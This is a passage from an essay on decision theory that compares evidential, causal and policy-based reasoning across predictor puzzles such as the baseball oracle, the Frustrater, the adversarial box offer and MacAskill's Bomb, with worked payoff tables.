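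- An agent who reasons about policies keeps the Yankees' win and the oracle's accuracy, and concludes that the oracle would not have said "win".

Leong believes the argument damages both EDT and CDT, since both take the prediction to apply to every option. That seems right about EDT. But a CDT agent holds fixed only that the oracle spoke, and allows that its words might be false of a bet she does not place. She can also agree that an agent with a different disposition would have heard something else, but she will deny that this matters, because she has already heard "win" and is deciding what to do next.

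A commenter on the post suggested replacing the oracle with someone who promises to *fix* the game so that the agent wins her bet. Betting on the Red Sox is then correct, because the promise holds whichever team she picks, as the EDT calculation assumes. The commenter also thought that the 90 per cent record and a perfect oracle contradict each other if the agent can bet as she likes. The table of policies shows that they are consistent for an agent with a constant policy, because the oracle adjusts its announcement to her bet and does not change the game.

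Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, answered Leong in the comments. He accepts that the oracle has to be right only about what actually happens. But an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know which of her options that will be. If she knew that the prediction failed for the Red Sox bet, she could place that bet and prove the oracle wrong. If she doesn't know where the prediction fails, she can use it only by treating it as correct under every option. Nesov thinks this is no stranger than considering each act as though it were possible, which she already does even though her decision procedure will produce only one.

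Nesov gives the example of an oracle that announces, "The world will follow the laws of physics!" If the agent is deterministic, every act except the one she will perform would break those laws. She still assumes the laws when she works out what each act would lead to, and she would be foolish not to. He also points out that people often use predictions without asking about their scope. Someone who hears that a taxi will arrive in one minute may as well fetch her coat. Another commenter objected that the taxi will come whether or not she fetches it, and that the oracles in these thought experiments say things more like "You will grab your coat in time for the taxi."

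Nesov's rule is reasonable, but what it recommends depends on what the agent is choosing. If she has heard "win" and applies the rule to a single bet, she has to suppose that she would win with the Red Sox too, which leads back to the EDT calculation and the loss of 70 cents a game. If she applies it to policies, she supposes that whatever the oracle says to an agent with a given policy is true, which the table of policies already assumes. The oracle can be right under every option while saying different things under different options. The trouble in the baseball case comes from also assuming that it says the same thing under each. Leong was not strongly opposed to constructing the alternatives so that the prediction stays correct in each.

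### Ahmed and Price's defence of EDT

Defenders of EDT often argue that one-boxing must be rational because one-boxers foreseeably end up richer. Arntzenius offers the baseball bet as a case where EDT agents foreseeably end up poorer. Ahmed and Price (2011) make two objections in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*.

They first argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that an effect comes before its cause. Such beliefs come up here because, if the oracle never errs whatever the agent does, its earlier words seem to depend on her later bet.

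Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells, a critic of EDT, accepts this objection and explains it by distinguishing what the agent expects before the announcement from what she expects after it. The figures for 100 bets of each kind illustrate the point.

| | Told "win" | Told "lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Yankees bets | 90 bets at +$1 | 10 bets at −$2 | +$70 |
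| 100 Red Sox bets | 10 bets at +$2 | 90 bets at −$1 | −$70 |

Red Sox bets do better in each column but worse overall, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Before the announcement, the agent should look at the totals, and an EDT agent who did would bet on the Yankees. After it, she knows which column she is in, and people in that column who bet on the Red Sox do better. She doesn't choose a bet she expects to do worse at either time. Anyone who claims that she does is combining her preference after the announcement with the averages from before it.

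This defence works against the charge that EDT agents knowingly choose the worse bet. But an EDT agent still knows before every game that she will change her mind whatever she hears, and Arntzenius considers this the real defect of EDT. He holds that new evidence alone should not move an agent's preferences in a direction she can foresee. He compares her later self to a friend with the same values and more information, whose advice she ought to trust. In the baseball case, an EDT agent would pay up to $1.40 a game to keep the oracle quiet.

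The baseball case gives some support to choosing policies, but it doesn't favour CDT over EDT. Wells considers a version in which the agent can pay a small fee before the series to silence the oracle throughout. An EDT agent pays, and so does a CDT agent who understands herself, because she can't rely on herself to bet on the Yankees after hearing that she will lose. An agent who will bet on the Yankees after either announcement doesn't pay.

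In another of Wells's cases, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and its contents are the same either way. A predictor predicts her choice and then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects her to pay. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. She will see the light before choosing unless she pays $2,000 not to.

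Nobody should pay $3,000 for a box she can have for nothing, but if the predictor is perfect, an EDT agent who looks at the light will pay whether it is on or off. When the light is on, an agent who pays is certain to find the cheque and gains $3,000, while one who takes the box free has one chance in three of finding the bill and gains about $2,667 on average. When the light is off, paying loses about $3,667 on average and taking the box free loses $4,000 for certain. Since the EDT agent knows in advance that she would pay after looking, she spends $2,000 not to look, then takes the box free and loses $1,000 a round on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 a round on average. An agent who chooses policies does the same, since the contents of the box don't depend on her policy.

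This case avoids the awkward features of the baseball bet. The predictor never has to fall silent, everyone has the same chance of the cheque, and Wells shows that the result holds if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Ahmed later objected that the comparison is still unfair, because EDT and CDT agents start with different beliefs about what they will do once they see the light. Weatherson (2024) replies in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that one-boxers and two-boxers also start with different beliefs about what is in the opaque box. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, defenders of EDT can't appeal to one-boxers' wealth either.

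Weatherson thinks that nobody who evaluates single acts should rely on these comparisons. He describes a guessing game in which an EDT agent averages 42 units and an agent who follows one version of CDT averages 127. If a single payoff is reduced from 400 to anything below 60, the EDT agent averages more, although neither agent considers that payoff at the only point where they choose differently. Schwarz similarly objects that an agent's greater success supports a theory only if everyone faced the same choice.

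An agent who chooses policies, by contrast, is trying to maximise the average over every announcement she might hear. Weatherson leaves open whether she can use such comparisons. But she can't use them to persuade anyone else to adopt her standard, because someone who judges acts by what can still happen will say that the average concerns games other than the one being played.

### Predictors that model situations that never arise

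In the standard Newcomb problem, the predictor needs to model only the situation the agent will actually be in. In counterfactual mugging and the transparent-box version, it must also predict how she would respond to a request she may never receive or a full box she may never see.

An oracle that tells an agent whether she will win her bet generally has to model how she would respond to the announcement. Suppose it models only how she would bet if it said nothing, and finds that she would bet on the Yankees, who are going to win. It tells her that she will win. She responds by betting on the Red Sox, and loses. The forecast was correct for the situation the oracle modelled, but the announcement put her in a different one. To avoid this error, the oracle has to consider how she would respond to each possible announcement and reject any that her response would make false.

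One of Leong's commenters describes an oracle that tests each prediction it might make by simulating a world in which it makes that prediction and checking whether it comes true. In some of these simulations, the agent hears a false prediction from something that looks just like a perfect oracle. So even an agent who knows that the oracle is never wrong in reality can trust an announcement only as far as she trusts that she is not in one of its simulations. Soares used a similar idea when he advised the homeowner in the termite letter problem to reason as though her situation might be inconsistent.

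An oracle that could perceive the future directly might not need a model. Dmitri Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge that is at least partly about the future and is caused by future events. Even an oracle with foreknowledge could not truthfully tell an agent that she will win if she would respond to the announcement by losing.

An agent's responses to announcements she never hears matter only if the predictor models her response to each possible announcement, rather than just the actual situation. Those responses then affect which announcement she does hear, and can be worth a lot of money. In Nesov's example, an oracle delivers a prediction and then charges an unavoidable fee of 100 units. The agent does best if she can ensure that the oracle is never able to give her a correct prediction.

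Suppose that the baseball oracle charges $100 in this way, and charges nothing when it is silent. An agent with a constant policy pays before every game. An agent who would bet on the Red Sox after "win" and on the Yankees after "lose" makes both announcements false whenever the Yankees are going to win, so she pays before only one game in ten. Her fees average $10 a game instead of $100. She saves money in the games where the oracle is silent, and it is silent because of how she would have bet if it had spoken.

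### The choice between $1 and $100

In Soares's cosmic-ray example, from the exchange that MIRI published, the announcement describes the agent herself. A truthful predictor tells her that she takes the $100 instead of the $1 if and only if the ray has struck her brain, in which case she also needs a $1,000 hospital visit. In Soares's full version, the ray has a tiny chance of striking and makes an agent do the opposite of what she would normally do.

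If an EDT agent believes the predictor, she takes the $1 unless the ray strikes, so the predictor's statement is true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 unless the ray strikes, so the statement would be false if made to them, and a truthful predictor could never make it.

If *r* is the chance that the ray strikes, an agent disposed to take the $1 receives 1 − 901*r* on average, and an agent disposed to take the $100 receives 100 − 1,099*r*, which is higher as long as *r* is below one-half. An EDT agent can defend taking the $1 as Ahmed and Price defend the Red Sox bet. Among people who have been truthfully told the statement, those who take the $100 have all been struck by the ray and are $901 worse off than those who take the $1. But the ray is equally likely to strike either kind of agent. The predictor can make the statement because she is disposed to believe it and act on it, and this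 disposition costs her $99 on almost every occasion.

The predictor could also have told the EDT agent the reverse, that she takes the $1 if and only if the ray has struck. She would then expect to lose $999 by taking the $1 and to gain $100 by taking the $100, so she would take the $100, and the statement would again be true. Both statements are self-consistent for her, just as "win" and "lose" can both be self-consistent for a gambler with a mixed policy. A predictor that never lies can get her to take either sum by choosing which statement to make. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 whichever statement they hear, so only the reversed statement is true of them.

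## Choosing sure money over boxes a predictor tries to empty

A predictor can ruin a gamble, without announcing anything, by predicting which box the agent will choose and leaving it empty. If the agent can take a small sure payment instead, she seems to have good reason to do so, but in the best-known case of this kind a CDT agent never does.

### The Frustrater

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), describe an agent who can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The two boxes contain $100 between them. Yesterday a reliable predictor, the Frustrater, forecast her choice and divided the $100 to thwart her. She knows all of this.

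| | Frustrater expected A | Frustrater expected B | Frustrater expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

A CDT agent gives the three forecasts probabilities *a*, *b* and *e*, which add up to 1, and holds them fixed while she compares her options. Box A is then worth 100*b* + 50*e* and box B is worth 100*a* + 50*e*. These values add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. The envelope is worth $40, so it never ranks first, whatever she believes about the forecast.

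Her beliefs do affect which box she prefers, which makes her choice unstable. If she expects to take A, she thinks A is probably empty and prefers B, but once she expects to take B, she prefers A.

An agent who reasons about policies observes nothing before choosing, so the policy formula reduces to one average payoff for each option. Suppose the Frustrater is right about a box-taker with probability *c*, and predicts the other box when it is wrong. Taking box A then earns $100 × (1 − *c*) on average, which is $10 when *c* is 90 per cent. The envelope is better once *c* exceeds 60 per cent.

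That assumption about errors favours box-takers most. If the Frustrater always predicts the envelope when it is wrong about a box-taker, she finds only $50 in those cases, and the envelope is better once *c* exceeds 20 per cent. If the errors divide evenly, the threshold is about 47 per cent. An EDT agent makes the same calculation, so she and the policy reasoner both disagree with CDT, and the case can't help to decide between EDT and policy reasoning.

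Although Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, they think that rationality requires taking the envelope here. An agent who takes a box and ends up poor can't use the two-boxer's usual excuse that the predictor gave her worse options, because the envelope and the boxes hold $140 between them whatever the Frustrater predicts. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, adds that nobody could run the Frustrater with transparent boxes, since any sensible agent would see where most of the money was and take it, and the predictor could not be reliable. Newcomb's problem can be run with transparent boxes. One-boxers would still end up richer, yet people on both sides typically agree that taking both boxes is rational in that version. This casts doubt on the argument that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers end up richer, but not on the same argument for taking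 the envelope.

Spencer and Wells mention a more ordinary case with the same structure, in which a commuter can take either of two highways or a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower, and which is which varies from day to day. If commuters think alike, whichever highway she picks is likely to be the slow one.

Spencer and Wells argue that a quantity can guide an agent's choice only if she can know which option she will choose and also know that this option maximises the quantity. They call this stable access. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem has it, because taking both boxes still pays more after she learns that she will take them. In the Frustrater, whichever option an agent supposes she will choose, another has a higher causal expected value. Spencer and Wells conclude that causal expected value is irrelevant there.

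This requires Spencer and Wells to give up a principle that two-boxers usually rely on, which is that an agent should not choose an option that is worse than another in every state she cannot influence. In their Semi-Frustrater, an agent presses a white or a black button and receives the contents of the matching box. One box holds $100 and the other nothing, and the predictor has put the money behind the button it expects her not to press. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. But the predictor has scanned only half her brain, and is right about 90 per cent of right-handed presses and 50 per cent of left-handed ones. Right-handed presses therefore average $15 and left-handed presses $50. Spencer and Wells tell her to use her left hand, even though pressing the same button with her right would pay $5 more whatever the boxes contain.

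They defend two-boxing with a weaker principle, that an agent must take the option that actually pays most if she can know which one it is and would still know it on the supposition that she takes it. This seems a reasonable way to separate the cases. A policy reasoner doesn't need to separate them, because the envelope, the left hand and one-boxing all pay more on average, but a two-boxer will reject the last of these.

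### Tossing a coin

If the agent has a fair coin that the Frustrater can't foresee, the envelope is no longer her best policy. She can take A on heads and B on tails, which earns her $50 on average however the predictor divided the $100 between the boxes. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $10 for the coin. So the policy argument for the sure $40 works only against choices that the predictor can forecast. If the Frustrater can guess her box 60 per cent of the time, tossing the coin earns $40 on average, the same as the envelope.

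Spencer and Wells rule out randomising by stipulation. They suggest that the agent may be unable to randomise, or that the Frustrater may be very good at detecting agents who do and may punish them severely. If the agent can't randomise, the envelope is best for her as long as she is predictable enough. If the Frustrater catches her with probability *d* and fines her *F* dollars, tossing a coin is worth 50 − *d* × *F*, so the envelope is better when the expected fine is more than $10. The Frustrater could instead empty both boxes when it sees her toss the coin. But if it emptied them in advance because it predicted a toss, she could no longer be sure that the boxes held $100 between them, and the case against CDT depends on her knowing that they do.

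A CDT agent also values tossing the coin at $50, but she always values one of the boxes at least as highly, so she never strictly prefers the toss and will not pay for it. Arif Ahmed turned this into an objection in 2014. In his example, a traveller must stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and Death has predicted where she will be and is waiting there. For a small fee, she can leave the choice to a coin whose result Death can't predict. According to Schwarz's commentary *Dicing with death*, tossing the coin would cut her chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2, but CDT seems to advise against it.

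James Joyce replies that if a traveller has no idea where Death is, she already gives herself a 50 per cent chance of surviving in either city, so she would be paying for a chance she thinks she has. The reply is correct by CDT's own standard. But if a hundred such travellers choose a city for themselves, nearly all of them die, whereas about fifty of a hundred who toss the coin survive. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, instead defends CDT by questioning Death's predictive power, which Lu thinks the story can't simply assume.

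### The adversarial offer

A box-taker in the Frustrater misses out on $40 but doesn't lose any money she already had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) changes the payoffs so that she does lose her own money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. Both believe that his prediction is right with probability 0.75, and she cannot randomise in a way he can't foresee.

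Whichever box she buys contains $3 only if the seller was wrong. She loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so the best policy is to buy nothing, which is what an EDT agent does.

A CDT agent buys a box. At least one box is full whatever the seller predicted, and both are full if he predicted she would buy neither. Her probabilities for the two boxes being full must add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more. She values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it for $1, but once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

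The seller can profit even if he predicts the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance. If he is right with probability 1/2 + *ε*, he can replace the $3 with an amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2*ε*). At 55 per cent accuracy, he could use $2.10. The buyer would value one box at $1.05 or more and lose about 5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

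Choosing by a coin flip that the seller can't predict would earn the buyer at least $0.50 on average. But a CDT agent has no reason to insist on flipping a coin. She considers it only when the boxes seem equally good, and even then she may break the tie by taking the first box in alphabetical order. Adding a cent to one box can be enough to remove the tie.

If the seller punishes randomising, the result depends on how he does it. If he leaves both boxes empty whenever he *predicts* that she will toss a coin, a CDT buyer may suspect that they are already empty, in which case she buys nothing and loses nothing. If he instead *watches* for a coin toss and then empties the boxes, tossing the coin causes her to lose about $1, so she avoids the coin and buys a box outright, as in the original offer.

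Losing money on average is weaker evidence against a theory than losing it for certain, because the two sides disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added an earlier step. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he tells the buyer that he will cancel Tuesday's offer if she pays him $0.20. He hasn't tried to predict whether she will pay, and she can't commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday.

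She could refuse on both days and lose nothing. But a CDT agent knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday. She treats that purchase like any other future event and expects it to cost her $0.25, so she pays the $0.20 and loses money for certain. An EDT agent who knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem is Tuesday's choice. Selling her a chance to undo her purchase afterwards would not have worked, because a buyer who foresaw herself undoing it might never buy.

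Spencer makes the same point in *An argument against causal decision theory* (2021) with the Frustrater. An agent must enter one of two rooms. In the first she gets $35, and in the second she faces the Frustrater but can take $40 for certain. A CDT agent expects that in the second room she would take a box and find it empty, so she chooses the $35. She does so even if the predictor is mediocre. In one of Spencer's examples, she picks the right box one time in five when one box holds all the money, and she values the second room at $26.

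Spencer doesn't think a sure loss is enough to refute a theory. In a case adapted from Ahmed, a CDT agent chooses between one box and two, then bets on whether the predictor was right. Her two choices can guarantee a $15 loss, although another pair would have guaranteed her $25. Spencer regards both choices as rational, because her earlier and later selves are like two players in a prisoner's dilemma, each with good reason to do what hurts them jointly. In the two-room case, by contrast, if she thinks A and B are equally likely to hold the $100, every option in the second room has an expected value above $35 according to CDT, both before and after she enters. Her only reason to avoid that room is that she doesn't trust herself, and Spencer argues that a rational agent never needs protection from her own choices.

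### Turning down a free $1,000

Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* doesn't require the agent to know that she will follow CDT later. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000 and the other nothing. She can take box A now, take box B now, or take $1,000 now and choose between the same boxes in five minutes. Five minutes ago, a brain scan found one of two signatures that indicate, with reliability *c*, which box she will ultimately take. The experimenters then put the million in the other box. Taking the $1,000 doesn't affect her signature, her eventual choice of box or the location of the million, and it gives her no evidence about any of them.

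It seems obvious that she should take it. Any policy that begins with the $1,000 earns exactly $1,000 more than the policy of going straight to the same box. But the causal values are as follows:

- box A now: 1,000,000 × the probability that the million is in A
- box B now: 1,000,000 × the probability that the million is in B
- the $1,000 first: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − *c*)

The first two add up to $1,000,000, so one of them is at least $500,000. If the scan is 99 per cent reliable, taking the $1,000 is worth only $11,000. A CDT agent turns it down whenever *c* is greater than 0.501.

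She might object that her opinion about the boxes will be the same in five minutes, so she will choose the same box as she would now and have $1,000 more. But "take the $1,000 and then box B" isn't one of her present options. She can only take the $1,000 and leave the choice of box to her later self. Under CDT, she judges a present option by what it would cause, given her current beliefs about the boxes, but treats a later choice as something that will happen to her. She knows that her later self will probably pick the empty box. She has just as much reason to think so about her present self, but under CDT she ignores this when choosing.

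Joyce's reply about the coin doesn't help here. If she thinks the million is equally likely to be in either box, then by her own estimate the gamble she would have after taking the $1,000 is as good as the one she has now, so turning down the money gains her nothing. Two-boxers say that the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is free and that taking it doesn't affect whether the million is there. Ahmed finds it ironic that both points are also true of the $1,000 that CDT tells her to refuse.

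A causal theorist could respond by evaluating whole plans. The plan "take the $1,000, then box B" beats "take box B now" by $1,000, and "refuse on Monday, buy nothing on Tuesday" beats paying $0.20. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT in which the agent follows the plan she would have wanted to commit to at the outset. This version avoids the certain loss but doesn't change her choice in the original offer, which has only one decision. She still holds the seller's prediction fixed and buys a box. Planning this way also makes her choice depend on when her first decision comes. If she decided whether to eat a peppermint the day before a predictor scanned her for Newcomb's problem, her plan would date from before the scan and she would take one box, even though the peppermint seems irrelevant.

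### Three causal replies

#### Risk aversion

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, suggests that people like the envelope in the Frustrater because it is the only safe option. Solomon uses a theory by Lara Buchak in which an agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of her probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability. Suppose she thinks it 50 per cent likely that the Frustrater expected the envelope and 25 per cent likely that it expected each box. A box then gives her a 75 per cent chance of at least $50 and a 25 per cent chance of $100. Its value is 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50, or $31.25, so she takes the envelope without giving any weight to what her choice would reveal.

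Causal theorists who think such caution is irrational can instead call the envelope's appeal a familiar kind of mistake. Solomon compares it to the Allais preferences, in which people prefer a certain prize to a gamble with a higher expected value but take the riskier gamble when no prize is certain. Solomon also points out that risk aversion doesn't support choosing Ahmed's coin, which is as dangerous as either city, and takes this as a sign that the explanation doesn't simply excuse CDT from every objection.

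But the reply depends on the amounts. If the boxes held $200 between them, an agent who squares her probabilities would value at least one box at $50 or more, whatever she believed about the prediction. She would take that box, and the Frustrater would still have emptied it. The agent would also be vulnerable to a version of the adversarial offer with a more accurate seller. She may decline when the seller puts in $3. But if a seller who is right 90 per cent of the time puts in $6, she values one box at $0.50 or more after subtracting its price, and loses $0.40 on average by buying it. Caution lowers the value of every gamble, so it doesn't address the objection that these particular gambles are rigged.

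#### Evidence too thin for probabilities

Borchert defends CDT by arguing that it gives no verdict about the Frustrater and so can't be wrong about it. The agent may know from the predictor's record how likely A is to be empty if she takes it, but the story gives her no basis for an unconditional probability that A is empty. Borchert compares this to an example by Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. No precise probability that the next item will be toothpaste seems justified. If the same is true of the boxes, the causal expected values are undefined.

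Borchert calls it bad dominance reasoning to answer that the chooser needn't pick a probability because the envelope loses under every one she could adopt. Under every assignment some box beats the envelope, but it isn't the same box each time. An option can be second best in every case and still be the sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which case she is in. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxing wins under every assignment, so a causal theorist can still recommend it.

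The agent could also get a probability by asking herself which box she is likely to take. Borchert objects that she would then be using her expectation that she will take A as a reason to take B, and that any probability she reached this way would change as soon as she acted on it. This seems to describe the problem correctly, but it is less clear that it excuses CDT, since it leaves the theory without an answer to a choice that many people find easy. Borchert grants that this makes CDT incomplete and suggests adding a rule for agents without precise probabilities.

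Under one such rule, she considers every probability assignment her evidence allows and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest value of a box may be $0, so she takes the $40. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that under the same rule she would decline the adversarial offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She would also prefer an unforeseeable coin to the envelope, because the coin is worth $50 under every assignment. But the rule respects causal dominance, so in the Semi-Frustrater she would use her right hand and average $15. The rule can also lead agents to refuse free information, which Borchert counts as a difficulty.

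#### Letting the probabilities settle

Other causal theorists, including Joyce and Arntzenius, think the agent decides too early. As she leans towards an option, she learns something about what the predictor probably did. They say she should update her calculation with this information and repeat until nothing changes. If she is deciding between Aleppo and Damascus, she ends up giving each an even chance and is indifferent between them, just as an EDT agent is indifferent between two equally bad options.

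In this process, leaning towards box A makes box B look better, and the reverse, but leaning towards the envelope makes both boxes look better. Solomon accepts that a risk-neutral agent who deliberates this way will become less and less inclined to take the envelope, until she is certain that she won't. The same happens with the $1,000 in Ahmed's case, where her deliberation can't settle while she gives any probability to taking it. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that one version of this approach, in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, often calculates expected utilities incorrectly. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

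Solomon gets a better result by combining deliberation with risk aversion. If the Frustrater is right 90 per cent of the time and the agent squares her probabilities as before, she ends her deliberation about 85 per cent confident that she will take the envelope and about 7 per cent confident that she will take each box. She is then indifferent between all three options, so the theory permits taking the envelope but doesn't require it.

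This is a problem for Solomon's answer to the case of the two rooms. Solomon argues that a risk-averse agent will take the envelope in the second room and so has no reason to settle for $35. But if she really has an 85 per cent chance of taking the envelope, she has only about an 87 per cent chance of leaving that room with $40 or more. Squaring that probability makes the room worth about $30 to her, so she takes the $35. Solomon's answer works only if she can be more confident of taking the envelope than her deliberation makes her.

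### Taking both boxes and the envelope

Spencer and Wells began with two judgements that many people share: a rational agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and takes the envelope in the Frustrater. EDT supports only taking the envelope, and CDT supports only taking both boxes. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer argue that holding both judgements is harder than it looks.

They build their case from two simpler ones. In the first, an agent can take an envelope containing at least $40 for free or pay $20 for it. A predictor has already added another $40 if it expected her to pay. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and a two-boxer will take the envelope without paying. The second is the Frustrater with $200 in the boxes instead of $100. In the combined case, she has four options, and the predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expected her to pay.

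| | Expected A | Expected B | Expected the envelope, unpaid | Expected her to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Take box B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay $20 for the envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Someone with both judgements should take the envelope without paying, because she has no more reason to pay than in the first case and the boxes are as thoroughly rigged as in the second. But neither EDT nor CDT recommends this. If the predictions are always right, she receives $0 from a box, $40 from the envelope and $60 if she pays, so an EDT agent pays. By CDT's calculation, paying is always $20 worse than not paying, and in every column the two boxes average $60 more than the envelope. A CDT agent therefore expects at least one box to be worth at least $60 more than the envelope, and she takes a box.

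A compromise between the theories doesn't help. Suppose the agent scores each option by a weighted average of its EDT and CDT values. If EDT gets more than half the weight, paying beats the free envelope. Otherwise, one of the boxes beats it.

Two theories that were meant partly to fit both judgements also fail. Dmitri Gallow's theory compares options in pairs, by how much better or worse each would look if the agent planned to take it. In the original Frustrater, an agent who plans to take a box expects it to contain $40 less than the envelope, while one who plans to take the envelope expects to miss out on only $10, so the theory favours the envelope. With $200 in the boxes, an agent who plans to take the envelope expects to miss out on $60, and the theory favours the boxes. Borchert and Spencer reply that doubling the money doesn't make the boxes any less rigged.

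Spencer's earlier theory handles the doubled boxes but goes wrong in the combined case. Under this theory, the agent should set aside details of the past, such as what the predictors did, until some option remains best on the supposition that she takes it. In the combined case, she has to set aside so much that she reaches the EDT answer and pays $20. But if one predictor fills the envelope and a different one fills the boxes, the theory implies that she should not pay, even though every option has the same EDT and CDT values as before.

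Borchert and Spencer infer that the two judgements may not be compatible. Their argument assumes that reasons that hold in each simple case still hold when the cases are combined. A defender of both judgements could deny this, but she would have to say what changes. An agent who reasons about policies avoids this difficulty. She pays the $20 and leaves with $60, but she already rejects taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

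## Paying a fixed cost to avoid an announced danger

Against the Frustrater, an agent who reasons about policies takes the sure payment and a CDT agent gambles. In a case devised by the philosopher William MacAskill, a predictor has announced that one option is deadly, and the other is safe but carries a small fee. Here the CDT agent pays the fee, and the agent who reasons about policies takes the option announced as deadly.

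### Bomb

In MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict her choice. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. It erred once in a trillion trillion cases. It wrote a note explaining that it had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, nobody else remains in the universe, and no predictor will ever affect her again.

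CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left because, if her algorithm output "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation. There would then be no bomb, and she would save $100.

The policy calculation also favours Left. Everyone takes Left when it is empty, so only her response to the bomb matters. *D* is the dollar value she puts on her life, and *ε* is the predictor's error rate.

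| Policy on seeing the bomb | Predictor right | Predictor wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Right | Bomb in Left, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing | 100 × (1 − *ε*) |
| Take Left | No bomb, pays nothing | Bomb in Left, dies | *D* × *ε* |

Taking Left is the better policy if *D* is less than 100 × (1 − *ε*)/*ε*. If *ε* is 10⁻²⁴, the break-even value is just under $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. Among a trillion trillion agents who would take Right, nearly all pay, and together they spend about $10²⁶. If the same number would take Left, none of them pay and on average one dies.

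An agent who updates on what she sees gives no weight to the cases without a bomb. She loses *D* if she takes Left and $100 if she takes Right, so she takes Right if her life is worth more than $100 to her. The two calculations use the same payoffs, but their break-even values of *D* differ by a factor of about a trillion trillion.

The policy argument for taking Left depends on the predictor's extreme accuracy. If the agent values her life at $10 million, taking Left is the better policy only if the predictor errs in fewer than about one in 100,000 cases. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, paying is the better policy as long as she values her life at more than $9,900. Policy reasoning therefore supports paying the fixed cost in any version of Bomb with a predictor of ordinary skill.

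One commenter on MacAskill's essay suspects that the horror of the death distorts people's judgement, since many would also refuse $100 to press a button with the same tiny chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Taking Left is then the better policy as long as the predictor errs less than one time in eleven. The fine is less gruesome, but an agent who sees it in Left and takes Left anyway still knows that she is paying $900 more than she would by taking Right.

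### What the predictor has to model

These averages assume that the agent's response to a bomb affects whether there is one. That may not hold, because MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. Suppose she saw an empty Left box. She would take it, as anyone would, and the predictor would forecast Left. The real agent would then find a bomb only if the predictor made its one-in-a-trillion-trillion error, however she responds to bombs. As another commenter points out, an updateless agent who found one would pay the $100 like everyone else. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent saw the bomb too.

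The note raises a related difficulty. If the predictor simulates the agent's real situation, including the note, it has to write the note before it runs the simulation, so it can't base the note on the result. It could leave everyone the same note, but then the note would almost always be false for an agent who would take Left. To leave an informative note, the predictor, like the baseball oracle, first has to work out how the agent would respond to it. It then leaves the note and plants the bomb only if the agent would take Right on seeing them.

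The forecast in the note is correct only if the agent who reads it would pay. An infallible predictor could never leave that note for an agent who would take Left, so MacAskill needs the tiny error rate for such an agent to face the bomb at all. If an agent were unsure of her own policy before reading the note, and gave paying and taking Left even chances, the note would be overwhelming evidence that she is going to pay.

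A defender of policy reasoning argued in July 2026 that this version of Bomb works like a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to release it. If the company refuses, it loses the data, but the criminal has wasted effort and risked arrest. The criminal therefore predicts the company's response first, and attacks only if the company would pay. The effort and the risk of arrest are the only additions to MacAskill's story, and they give the predictor a motive to spare those who would refuse. A company that always refuses will still lose its data if a criminal misjudges it, but on this view the policy is good despite that loss.

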